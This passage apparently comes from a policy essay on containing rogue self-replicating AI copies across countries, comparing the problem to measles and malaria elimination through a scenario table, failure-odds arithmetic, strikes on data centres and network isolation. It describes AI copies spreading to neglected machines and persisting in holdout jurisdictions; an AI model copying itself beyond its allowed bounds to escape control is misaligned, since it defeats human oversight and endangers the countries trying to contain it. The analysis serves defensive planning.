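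A more dangerous option is force. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's loss of control over its AI would endanger every other state, and that rivals may threaten to sabotage dangerous projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They are writing mainly about projects that governments still control, so using the same methods against rogue copies in a holdout jurisdiction extends their argument. Force would work best if the copies were at a few large sites. It could also start a war, especially if the attackers were wrong about who was responsible. Participants in the exercises by Smith and colleagues kept arguing over that question.

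### When AI would resemble measles

How closely a rogue AI would resemble measles depends on how much hardware each copy needs, how many holdouts there are, and whether networks connect the holdouts to cleared countries. The table compares five cases. The classifications are inferences, and all assume that cleared countries take down copies at a reasonable rate.

| Hardware per copy | Holdouts | Network | Spread in cleared countries | Harm from abroad | Nearest counterpart |
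|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | Many countries | Open | Frequent arrivals, lasting spread on neglected machines | High | Measles in the United States, 2025–2026 |
| One chip | One small country | Open | Fewer arrivals, occasional outbreaks | Limited by local hardware | Measles in the Americas, 2003–2016 |
| Thousands of chips | A few small countries | Open | Rare and conspicuous | Few copies, each potentially very capable | Malaria after elimination, for spread only |
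| Thousands of chips | One major power | Open | Rare and conspicuous | High and lasting | None |
| Either | Any number | Cut off | Only what people carry in | Very low | Nunavut early in the COVID-19 pandemic |

Hardware needs matter partly because they determine how many countries could become holdouts. Researchers cited in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found large cloud sites with AI chips in only 33 countries. If each of those countries independently had a 95% chance of clearing its territory and keeping it clear, the chance that all 33 would succeed would be 0.95³³, or about 18%. If the AI could run on consumer hardware, nearly every country could host it, and at the same odds the chance that all 193 members of the United Nations would succeed would be about 1 in 20,000. Countries would not act independently, since they could help or pressure one another, but a model small enough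 for consumer hardware would still leave many more countries that could fail.

Rogue AI would most resemble measles in how a small model spreads. Copies would keep arriving, most would fail to establish themselves, and a few would reach neglected machines where they could multiply. Against such a model, the measles record suggests that a country should look for local gaps in its defences, respond early and distrust national averages. The record is a poor guide to how safe the country would be, however, because copies abroad could still attack it.

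A very large model would spread less like measles and more like malaria in countries that have eliminated it, where imported cases hardly ever lead to others, so clearing could last a long time with modest effort. But if the holdout were a major power with plenty of chips, cleared countries could have almost no copies at home and still face a serious threat. Measles has no equivalent, so its record can't help us judge that threat.

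The analogy with measles fits best if a holdout jurisdiction is cut off from the network, because copies there could then do little harm unless someone carried them across the border. Isolating one small country would disrupt the rest of the world far less than the global internet shutdown that Vermeer considered. But every country connected to the holdout would have to cut its links, since traffic could otherwise pass through those that didn't.

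A country could also move between rows of the table. The smallest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests runs on a single data-centre chip, and they expect models of that size to fit on high-end gaming hardware. If smaller models become as capable as today's largest ones, a country that had learned to clear a few conspicuous data centres might have to clear millions of home computers.
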